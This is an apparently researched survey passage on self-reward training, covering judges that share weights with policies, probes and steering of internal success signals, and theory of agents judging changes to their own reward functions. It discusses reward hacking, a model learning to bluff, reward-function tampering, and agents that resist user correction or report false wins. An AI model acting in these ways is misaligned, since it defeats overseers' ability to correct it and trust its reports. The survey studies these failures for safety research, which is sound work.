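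Self-scored instructions did no visible harm when the training mixture also contained preference data. The judge trained on that mixture scored 84.7, slightly above the separate judge trained only on preferences. Lu and colleagues present the paper's headline score of 85.2 as a sign that a model can teach itself to judge, which can mislead readers because the mixture that produced it contained no self-scored instructions.

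### Judges with their own weights

The judge in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) improved during training, but it didn't share weights with the policy. In this system, a challenger writes difficult tasks, a solver answers them, and the judge scores the answers. The challenger and solver both started from a Qwen3 base model. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model from another family. Over ten rounds, its accuracy on RM-Bench, another fixed set of answer pairs, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain came on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%.

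Chu and colleagues based the judge's training labels on two assumptions, not on the judge's own scores. They assumed that the solver's answer to a task would be better than the challenger's, because only the solver had trained to answer, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks would be better than one written in a single pass. To check the labels, they had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, compare the answers. In the first round, its judgments matched 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels but only 21.1% of the subtask labels. The two kinds made up equal parts of the training data, so its judgments matched only about 55% of the labels overall.

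The subtask labels became reliable from the fourth round on, as the solver improved. The judge probably withstood the early rounds partly because it had already learned from a large set of preference data and each round gave it only eight updates. The "zero data" in J-Zero's full name refers to the training loop, not to the judge's earlier training.

Letting the judge change also helped the policy. With a frozen judge, the solver stopped improving after about three rounds and finished with an average score of 34.5 across all benchmarks, compared with 37.6 when the judge kept learning. A developer who froze every judge to prevent drift would lose this benefit.

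*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that a separate judge can also go wrong, in tests on robot arms in simulation and on driving systems. In each round, a judge inside the training loop helped choose the policy's training data and estimated whether the new policy was better. A sealed judge, whose test cases and scoring were hidden from the training process, measured the same change. The paper divides the difference between the two estimates into judge error, which is the in-loop judge's mistake on its own data, and a transfer gap, which arises when a real gain on that data doesn't carry over to new conditions.

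In the driving experiments, the in-loop judge was a critic that predicted a driving score between 0 and 1 from a frozen encoder's features. It retrained each round, on true scores in some runs and on its own preferences in others. In the first round, the critic trained on true scores overstated the policy's gain by 0.045, and the critic trained on its own preferences overstated it by 0.095, of which 0.070 was judge error. The self-labelled critic approved a worse policy in all three of its runs, while the critic trained on true scores never did. Since the critics differed only in their labels, this is good evidence that self-labelling can damage a judge even without shared weights.

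The damage included leniency but also excessive pessimism, which critics developed in later rounds. In a separate set of runs, the critic approved only one of 11 new policies that the sealed judge confirmed were better.

The robot arms' in-loop judge was a classifier that labelled attempts as successes or failures and then retrained on its own labels. In one round it accepted 65 of 196 failures, many of which looked like successes because the arm was holding the object at the edge of the basket. In another run, the classifier could no longer recognise failures after a round of retraining on data that contained none. But freezing the classifier beforehand would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions, and every run would have kept the same policies. Most of the classifier's errors therefore came from the policy's new behaviour, much as in Zhou's experiments.

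### Proofs that come with a self-assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, learned partly from its own judgements, but its developers tied those judgements to expert scores. They first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and a mathematician's.

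This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, again on expert ratings, to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. After they added its ratings to the verifier's reward, its average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This is weak evidence that the analyses improved, since the verifier was trained to raise that same rating. The verifier's accuracy at predicting expert scores, a more independent measure, stayed the same.

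The policy then started from the verifier's weights and learned to write a proof followed by a self-assessment. When the output followed the required format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m rates the written self-assessment. Suppose a proof is worthless and the verifier scores it 0. The policy gets nothing if it claims full marks, but up to 0.24 if it gives an accurate account of the failure. In Africa and Ting's experiment an inflated grade was the reward, whereas here it reduces the reward. Shao and colleagues had seen the need for this: before such training, the policy tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

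The policy and the verifier were separate copies while the policy trained, so updates to the policy couldn't change the verifier. In the next round, the verifier started from a checkpoint that could both write and check proofs. Its judgments could therefore drift between rounds, but it then trained on labelled proofs again. The final model wrote and checked proofs with a single set of weights. Experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it hadn't fully solved, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

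Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a similar anchor for tasks without an answer key. According to Kimi, the model acts as its own critic on these tasks, and training on tasks with checkable answers keeps updating the critic. Nain, in *Kimi K2*, adds that the developers first trained the critic on public and in-house preference data, and that it compares pairs of answers against written criteria, some from human annotators. Checkable tasks can correct a critic that misjudges maths or code. It is less certain that the correction carries over to research reports or fiction, because a critic could get better at spotting wrong answers and still overrate a confident style.

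### Shared weights or the source of the labels

The table summarizes the systems. Its measures aren't comparable between rows, and a judge's final score doesn't always show how the judge changed during training.

| System | Shared weights? | What trained the judge | Change in the judge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan | Yes | Human-ranked examples, then only side effects of self-reward | Improved from 78.7% to 81.7% during self-reward | Held-out human rankings |
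| Batjargal and Tomuro | Yes, one adapter | Program pairs labelled by unit tests, at low weight | Unknown | None for the judge |
| Lu and colleagues, with preference data | Yes | Preference rankings | Improved from 57.2 to about 85 | RewardBench |
| Lu and colleagues, without preference data | Yes | Side effects of other training | Improved from 57.2 to 62.4 | RewardBench |
| Chu and colleagues | No | Pairs ordered by how the system produced them | Improved from 92.6% to 94.0% | RM-Bench |
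| Huang and colleagues, driving | No | True scores or its own preferences | Larger error with its own preferences | Sealed driving score |
| Shao and colleagues | Between rounds, and in the final model | Expert scores, later automatic labels | Same accuracy, higher-rated analyses | Expert scores and the meta-verifier |
| Kimi | Same model in both roles | Preference data and checkable tasks | Unknown | None known |

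The source of the labels explains these results better than weight sharing does. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference data but kept the weights shared, the judge's score fell by more than 20 points. Huang and colleagues kept the weights separate, and the overstatement doubled when they replaced true scores with the critic's own preferences. No experiment isolates the effect of sharing as well. The closest is Lu and colleagues' comparison with a separate judge. The shared judge did slightly better, but it had also trained on more kinds of data. A proper test would train shared and separate judges on the same labels and score a fixed set of answers at every checkpoint.

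None of these studies found a judge that became more lenient because leniency raised its reward, which is unsurprising when training doesn't reward lenient verdicts.

There is also a mathematical reason why a judge needs information from outside its own scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a judge that writes yes-or-no criteria for comparing a set of answers. One way to train it without labels is to reward criteria that separate the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v(1 − v). A criterion that three of four answers meet gets a reward of 0.1875, but so does its opposite, which only one answer meets. The reward can't distinguish criteria that favour better answers from criteria that favour worse ones, so the method adds answers with a known ranking to make that distinction.

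That information can come from unit tests instead of people, or from J-Zero's assumptions about which answer is better, provided those assumptions are usually right. Yuan's result is a partial exception, because the judge improved slightly over two rounds in which it chose all the preference pairs itself. But it had started from human rankings, and two rounds are too few to tell whether the improvement would have lasted.

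Anchoring a judge at the start may not be enough if its later labels come from the system itself. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. This could happen in DeepSeekMath-V2, where automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds. The system checked each proof many times and gave it full marks if no check found a valid problem, so proofs with a kind of error that the verifier always missed would enter its next training set as correct. Shao and colleagues found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgements, but only a comparison of this kind can reveal an error that the verifier misses every time.

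## Signs of an internal evaluator in language models and whether it steers

The verdicts described so far were all outputs, such as a written grade or the probability of a "Yes". A model might also hold an estimate of its own success in its hidden states without writing it down. If that estimate affected what the model wrote next, it would be an internal evaluator, and self-reward training might change it along with the model's answers.

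Evidence of an internal evaluator would include a signal that researchers can read and that tracks whether the model's current attempt will succeed. Changing the signal should affect the later text as a new estimate of success would, for instance by making the model carry on or start again. The same signal should work on different tasks, since one that works only in arithmetic may just reflect some feature of arithmetic problems. It should also survive further training, or at least change in ways researchers can follow. A signal that met all these conditions still might not amount to a goal, which is a separate dispute.

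### Reading a signal and changing it

As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a list of a few thousand numbers called the hidden state. A linear probe turns that list into a prediction:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on answers already marked right or wrong. The weights define a direction, and the prediction rises as the hidden state moves along it. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones.

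Activation steering adds a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along it. If v has length 1, the two operations are

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

A probe can predict success from information the model doesn't use. Suppose the hidden state holds two copies of an estimate of success and later layers use only one. A probe fitted to the other copy predicts success just as well, but steering along it does nothing. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with success, such as how easy the question is. Steering can mislead too, because a large enough push in almost any direction changes the text, and shorter or less hesitant answers can be mistaken for a change in the model's estimate.

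Pushing up a model's internal evaluator should make the model check its work less, so its accuracy may well fall. Many steering studies measure accuracy, which shows whether a steering direction is useful but gives only indirect evidence about whether it carries an evaluation.

### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) provide some of the best evidence for an internal evaluator in *The Value Axis*. They studied Qwen3-8B with a guessing game in which a player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. After a success or five failed attempts, the game moves to a new paragraph with the same rule. The player works out the rule between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on succeeds on the first try.

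Jiang and colleagues generated 300 of these games with 50 different rules. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in Qwen's style, so they could choose when the discovery happened. They then took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it where the text satisfies the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the split comes at the dash. The value axis is the average difference between Qwen's hidden states after the split and before it:

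$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\bar h^{\,c}_{\text{after}} - \bar h^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

where C is the set of games and each h̄ is an average over tokens. Most of their results use the axis from layer 21.

On 25 new rules, the axis separated tokens after the split from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95. The axis could partly encode position, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, which makes this result less impressive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may contain quirks of how they built it. Their tests on other tasks are more informative.

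One experiment used 455 questions from the AIME competition. After Qwen had written a solution, the researchers asked it whether its answer was correct. The hidden state lay further along the axis when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no", and the reverse held when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. The reading just before the reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUROC above 0.75. Readings along the axis were also lower in solutions that backtracked, even after controlling for length, and dropped sharply just before Qwen wrote a phrase like "Wait" or "Actually".

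On 225 programming problems, correct solutions had higher readings on average than altered versions. The difference was 1.05 standard deviations when the researchers shuffled the lines and 0.69 when they replaced the variable names with single letters. It was smaller for real bugs and syntax errors, even though a program with single-letter names normally still works. The axis therefore seems to respond at least as much to how orderly code looks as to whether it works.

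Jiang and colleagues then steered the model by adding the axis to the hidden state at every token. Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to answer that a half-finished solution would turn out right and less likely to answer that it would turn out wrong, so the effect wasn't simply a bias towards the word "yes". Qwen also backtracked less when steered towards high value and more when steered towards low value. In programming, steering towards high value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), while steering towards low value produced long ones with rambling comments. Steering at several later layers had similar effects.

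An evaluator would produce this pattern, but a direction for tone could produce much of it too. The researchers counted a solution as backtracking if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so steering might suppress the phrases without making the model reconsider any less. Fewer comments can be a change of style, and in one example the model used the same algorithm with and without steering. The model's replies about its chances are harder to explain as a change of style. A stronger test would check whether steering towards low value makes the model switch methods, and whether steering towards high value makes it continue past an error it would otherwise catch.

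The axis also doesn't seem to determine what the model chooses. When Jiang and colleagues asked the model to pick a word from a list, steering one of the listed words along the axis didn't make the model pick it more often. Steering along another direction, which they built by comparing the paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph before it, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They conclude that the value axis reflects the model's confidence in its current course, not how desirable an option is.

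### Correctness that steering could not improve

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a signal of correctness in a looped model's hidden states but failed to improve the model's answers by steering. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The one Kirin studied, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. On logic puzzles, a probe reading the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Kirin excluded solutions in which a detector found an answer already stated.

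Question difficulty could explain much of this. On 1,164 further puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as the number of rules, scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the result, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. But even this signal may reflect how early an answer reaches a conclusion rather than whether it is right. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. A separate language model given only the visible text did about as well as the probe.

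Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction:

- the probe's own weights
- the difference between average hidden states for successful and unsuccessful answers
- a rescaled version of the probe's direction
- the gradient of a probe's score
- a small trained network derived from a classifier
- another trained to make the correct answer more likely when the model reads a given text
- a third trained by reinforcement learning on the model's success.

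Steering gave no consistent gain on held-out questions, but the tests were tiny, with most using 6 to 12 tasks. The network trained by reinforcement learning was tested on 12 tasks with four samples each. It got 23 of 48 answers right with steering, 22 with steering in a random direction and 21 without steering.

The pushes were also very weak, and where Kirin recorded the position, they applied only at the last token of the prompt. The directions came from earlier probes, not from the one used to read correctness before the answer. So the experiment can't rule out a signal that affects reasoning. Kirin compares these signals to a fuel gauge, since pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. But a driver who looks at the gauge may drive differently. Testing whether the model uses the signal would require measuring how often it rechecks a step or gives up, as well as its success rate.

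In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched far more thoroughly in a far smaller model, a network with 3 million parameters that they trained from scratch on ChainSearch. ChainSearch is a version of the Countdown puzzle in which the model writes out its search and marks each retreat with the word BACK. In one puzzle, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. Multiplying 6 by 75 leaves the target out of reach, so the model has to go back. Multiplying 10 by 50 and then subtracting 75 solves it. A program can check whether the target is still reachable, so every step has an exact label.

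Probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early in the search, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. Steering didn't help, whether the direction came from a probe, a difference of averages or direct optimisation for a correct final answer. In the best results on 256 puzzles, two methods each fixed five answers, but one spoiled four and the other spoiled three. Steering with probe directions in all 22 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, fixed three answers and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

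The model's use of BACK is better evidence about an internal evaluator than its score is. If an internal evaluator guides the search, steering the model towards "unreachable" should make it backtrack more often, and steering it towards "reachable" should make it continue even from a dead end. Nwadike and colleagues report that steering changed how often the model wrote BACK and how long its searches were, but the changes followed no common pattern that resembled better reasoning. Their model had learned to imitate searches written by an algorithm, so it may have learned when BACK usually appears without needing a general estimate of its chances of success. A large model trained by reinforcement learning could differ.

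### A correctness direction that raised accuracy

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) raised accuracy by steering towards correctness. They told three models to answer maths problems without showing any working. For each attention head, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted the average for questions the model went on to get wrong from the average for those it got right.

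Correctness was readable in most heads, yet steering the heads where it was most readable often did harm. On one test it cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from a little over 40% to 23.6%. Dutta and colleagues instead chose eight heads by their effect on the first word of the answer, preferring those that would favour words common at the start of right answers. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the gains were large:

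| Model | Accuracy when told to answer directly | Same prompt with steering | Accuracy when told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

The controls show that both the heads and the direction mattered. On harder problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. In a comparison on GSM8K, reversing the direction cut Llama's accuracy from 65.0% without steering to 46.8%.

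These controls don't establish what the direction means. Correct answers often began with "To", such as "To find the total", and the method selects heads that promote such openings. The steered models wrote out a short derivation, although the prompt had asked for the answer alone. Gemma's answers to one set of simple word problems grew from 3 tokens to 51. Writing out the working is enough to explain most of the improvement, since the models do about as well or better when just told to reason step by step. The direction may reflect whether the model is about to work through the problem or answer at once, rather than an estimate of success. Steering a model that must answer in a single number would help distinguish the two explanations.

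This may also be why steering worked here and not on ChainSearch. Dutta and colleagues' models could already derive answers, but the prompt discouraged it, so steering could switch on a useful behaviour. The ChainSearch model, by contrast, already wrote out every step.

Steering along the value axis made Qwen3-8B explain its programs less, while steering along the COMPASS direction made Qwen3-4B write out more of its working. The models and tasks differ, but both directions correlate with success, so that correlation alone doesn't determine what steering along a direction will do.

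### What further training does to the signal

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences changes the value axis's readings. They used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After training, the models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. When the researchers put each listed word in turn into the model's reply, the preferred word had the highest reading 36.2% of the time, up from 21%. The effect carried over to ordinary sentences and to programming, where the model wrote fewer comments when a program used the preferred word in its names.

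"Accordion" is no better an answer than "dolphin", so the reading rose because training had favoured the word. If a model accepted its own wrong answer, self-reward could reinforce that error and raise its reading in the same way. But the readings changed much less than the behaviour did. The models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, while it had the highest reading on the axis in little more than a third of tests. Much of the new preference may therefore be a habit that doesn't depend on this signal.

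Reinforcement learning may also use a signal the model already has. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in mazes whose symbols had no emotional associations. A direction taken from punished runs caused backtracking, uncertainty and refusal on unrelated tasks, and the direction for rewarded runs was nearly its opposite. Both directions had the same effects on models that had not been trained on the mazes. The effects also largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on training with a reward.

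A direction found before training may not be the right one afterwards. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation before and after training with GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The average cosine similarity was about 0.45 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), and it was lowest in the middle layers. Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers transferred better between related models. Probes fitted on the version with the most reinforcement learning worked almost as well on two earlier versions as probes fitted on those versions.

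A signal can also survive training but lose its influence on the model's answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering "derivable" earned a fixed reward, even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earned a reward only if the model also supplied supporting work that a checker accepted. When the honest answer earned too little on average, the model learned to bluff by calling nearly everything derivable. On the simpler version of the task, a probe fitted before training could still recover the correct answer from the hidden states of a model that had collapsed into bluffing.

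### Testing for an evaluator under self-reward

No published study seems to have tracked a direction of this kind through self-reward training. The nearest evidence concerns the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training on self-certainty made a model more confident in both right and wrong programs. Its confidence then distinguished right programs from wrong ones less well than the confidence of a model trained with GRPO. An internal signal might have weakened in the same way, or it might have persisted, as it did in the bluffing model.

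A researcher could test this by training copies of one model with different rewards: its own verdict, an answer key, and random numbers. The random reward would show how much training alone changes the hidden states. Before training, the researcher would fit a probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions, matched for length, so that the probe couldn't rely on difficulty or verbosity. The researcher would then run every checkpoint on those same answers and on a labelled sample of its own new ones.

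At each checkpoint, the researcher would compare the original probe with a newly fitted one. If only the new probe works, the signal has moved to another direction. If neither works, the model has probably lost the information, or at least no longer holds it in a form that a linear probe can read. If both work while the model gives full marks to wrong answers, its written grades no longer reflect the information in its hidden states. The researcher would also track the average probe reading for wrong answers, because AUROC, like pairwise accuracy, doesn't change when all readings rise by the same amount.

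Ablation would show whether the model uses the signal. If removing the direction before training doesn't make the model's grades less accurate, there is little reason to think they depend on it. If removing it after training still leaves the model writing "1.0" every time, the model has probably learned to give that grade without using the signal. To test whether the signal helps the model write convincing wrong answers, a researcher could remove the direction while the model writes and check whether a frozen judge accepts fewer of them. Sharpening needs no evaluator, so a run rewarded for confidence would make a useful comparison.

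Ablation can also damage the model more generally. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) located the 1% of hidden-state coordinates that a probe relied on most to predict success. Setting them to zero in a single layer cut a model's score on a maths test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates hardly changed the score, and factual recall barely changed in the layer where they tested it. But a model that had lost only its estimate of its own success should still solve some problems, so a score of 1.2% suggests wider damage. Xu and colleagues note that the chosen coordinates overlap with unusually large ones, which the network may need for other reasons. A self-reward experiment would therefore need to remove other directions of similar size for comparison, and to check that the model can still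 write fluently and do simple sums.

A more targeted test would be to insert a wrong step into a half-finished solution and let the model continue. If the model has an evaluator, the signal should fall and the model should correct the step. The researcher would then repeat the run while holding the signal at its level from before the error. If the model continues without correcting the error, the signal helped cause the correction in the first run. Running the test before and after self-reward training would show whether training had weakened the signal's response to errors or its effect on what the model does next. If the model still corrects the error while the signal is held, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network may represent the same estimate in several directions and could still use the others.

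## Agents that use their current values to judge changes to themselves

Training can change any weight in a model, including those that an internal evaluator depends on. One way to keep the evaluator stable is to have it judge proposed changes before they happen. The agent uses its current values to judge a future in which its values are different, and avoids the change if that future looks worse.

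### Current-reward optimisation

Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who they think may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering, while designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) allows a rewrite only after the program has proved that it gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the program doesn't simply take the first improvement it finds. Replacing the utility function with one that is always at its maximum would normally fail this test, because the proof uses the old function. The program must also pass up any improvement that it can't prove is better.

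Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general principle, current-reward optimisation. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time k maximises the sum on the left. A current-reward agent maximises the one on the right:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Θ_t again denotes the reward parameters in force at time t, and m is the last time step. On the left, the reward function in force at each future time scores the state at that time, while on the right, the current reward function scores all future states.

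In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the initial parameters reward rocks and penalise the diamond. An ordinary agent gains by flipping the diamond parameter, because it then gets 3 per step for having the rocks and the diamond in the goal area, instead of 2 for the rocks alone. A current-reward agent that foresees this outcome leaves the parameter alone, because the outcome is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 under the initial parameters.

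### Protecting the reward function or ignoring changes to it

Everitt and colleagues call that agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to abandon earlier plans when one's aims change. The agent predicts how its later self would act under a different reward function, so it tries to preserve its current one, even from correction. In the gridworld, it avoids both the parameter tiles and the user, who would correct the parameters, and it keeps gathering rocks.

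A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will use its current reward function to choose all its later actions. Changing the parameters therefore does not affect the value of a plan, so the agent neither seeks changes nor avoids them. It passes the user on its way, gets the corrected parameters, and gathers diamonds. It may waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to remove them.

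In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already proved results about similar agents, which can rewrite their own utility function at any step.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Effect of a rewrite on its later actions | Attitude to a rewrite | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The rewritten one | Makes no difference to the result | Seeks it | Caring only about its own survival |
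| Ignorant | The current one | Ignored | Indifferent | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | The current one | Foreseen | Avoids harmful ones | Resisting correction |

Their example is a chess program that discovers a command that makes its utility function return 1 in every situation. Using the command is optimal for the hedonistic agent. The realistic agent foresees that it would then stop trying to win, which is bad according to its current utility function, so it doesn't use the command. The ignorant agent leaves this effect out of its calculation and may or may not use the command.

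The ignorant and realistic agents correspond to the TI-ignoring and TI-considering ones, but the two papers emphasise different consequences of indifference to changes. The 2016 paper warns that an indifferent agent might damage itself, while the later one points out that indifference allows a user to correct the agent. Both are right, since such an agent doesn't distinguish corrections from accidents. Even the realistic agent protects only its own utility function, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that it might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

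Self-reward can resemble either the hedonistic agent or the ignorant one. With the full gradient, the judge-side term pushes the judge toward giving higher scores, much as the hedonistic agent prefers a utility function that assigns higher utility. Stop-gradient removes that term, but the update still does nothing to prevent the judge from drifting, so self-reward then resembles the ignorant agent.

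### The conditions that shared weights break

Everitt and colleagues' results depend on conditions that a designer could easily overlook. The reward function must be private, meaning that its parameters don't directly affect the world. If others could read them, for instance, an agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward function must also be state-based, meaning that the score depends on the state and not on the parameters in force when the state occurs. For a TI-considering agent, the parameters must also carry no information about how the world works, because otherwise the agent might change them just to learn from the user's reaction. When all three conditions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence the reward function is to preserve it.

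Shared weights violate the privacy condition, or at least remove the reason for relying on it. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, the reward parameters affect later actions only by determining what the agent optimises. When a language model is both policy and judge, the same weights also determine everything else about how it writes, including its vocabulary and skill at arithmetic. Such an agent might have a good reason, unrelated to reward, to change its reward parameters. For example, an update might make its proofs much better but its judging slightly worse. If the agent scored the new proofs by its current standard, it might accept the update, even though the weakened judge would then guide later training.

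The other two conditions can still hold. A judge that scores only the text of an answer is still state-based. If it marks answers to fixed maths problems, its weights don't affect which answers are correct. Using a frozen copy of the judge restores privacy.

### Treating reward as evidence

An agent that protects its current values can't easily learn better ones. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to solve this by treating reward as evidence about an unknown utility function instead of as the thing to maximise. The agent starts with a probability for each of several possible utility functions and updates these probabilities when it observes a reward.

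By itself, this doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can manipulate the evidence to favour values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a chess-playing agent considers two utility functions, both of which give a neutral position a value of 0. It assigns probability 2/3 to the one that gives a lost game −1, and 1/3 to the one that gives it +1. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the less likely function gives a lost game a value of 1, so the agent would become certain of that function and count its loss as a success.

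Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, and C(r | s) the probability, by its current beliefs about utility functions, that the state really has value r. An action is allowed only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The rigged sensor fails this test because it makes a reward of 1 certain when the agent's beliefs give it a probability of only 1/3. With every allowed action, the observed reward drops out of the agent's objective, which becomes the expected utility of the state under its current beliefs. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

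The restriction stops the agent from choosing an action because of the conclusion it will produce, but the agent can still learn from the reward it observes. Similarly, opening a fridge shouldn't by itself make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. The restriction also avoids a problem with updating the agent's values at each step and maximising the latest version. Such an agent would have a reason to stop learning so that it would keep its current values.

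In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which a faulty sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. But it had to derive its initial beliefs from two states known to be free of tampering, and the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The test can also miss a broken sensor, such as one stuck at 0 in a neutral chess position, where both utility functions predict a reward of 0.

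### An agent inside its own utility function

These designs assume an agent can use its current values directly. If its utility function is too hard to compute, the agent has to estimate the result, and its decisions may affect what it is estimating.

An AI system might be designed to want whatever an ideal human society would choose after long reflection. It can't simulate that society, so it reasons about what the society would decide. It might conclude that the society would build an exact copy of the system to study the question, and that the copy could take over the deliberations. The copy makes the same decisions as the system. If the system decides that it would take over and make the society's values easy to satisfy, it has in effect chosen its own utility function. Evaluating futures by its current values no longer prevents this, because those values depend on the decision it is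 making. A possible solution is for the system to ignore its influence on its own values, much as a TI-ignoring agent does.

Error exploitation is a more ordinary version of this problem, because the judge has no standard beyond the verdicts the network would give, and the policy's answers can influence those verdicts.

Some alignment researchers object that this framing of wireheading treats reward as something the agent wants. In training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, so they would rather ask which rewards, given in which order, produce good values. A system that came to care about diamonds before it knew it was being trained might go on caring about them afterwards. Others reply that training can't penalise a system for aiming at the reward signal itself, because an equally capable system with that aim earns at least as much reward as one that cares about the task.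 These positions are partly compatible, because training could be unlikely to produce a system that aims at reward even if it can't rule one out.

### Testing an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned current-reward optimisation into a practical training method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They applied it to small agents that learn from stored transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. Each agent learns a reward model, which predicts immediate reward, and a value function, which predicts total future reward.

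When a new transition arrives with a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two temporary copies of the agent. One trains on the stored transitions and the other on the same transitions plus the new one, for the same number of updates. The method then simulates how each resulting policy would behave from the same starting states. It scores a simulated run of n steps by

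$$\hat G_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

where R_ψ is the reward model, Q_θ is the value function and γ is the discount factor. Both stay frozen at their current settings during the test. If the policy that learned from the new transition scores at least as well on average, the agent stores the transition and can learn from it. Otherwise the method discards it and resets the environment.

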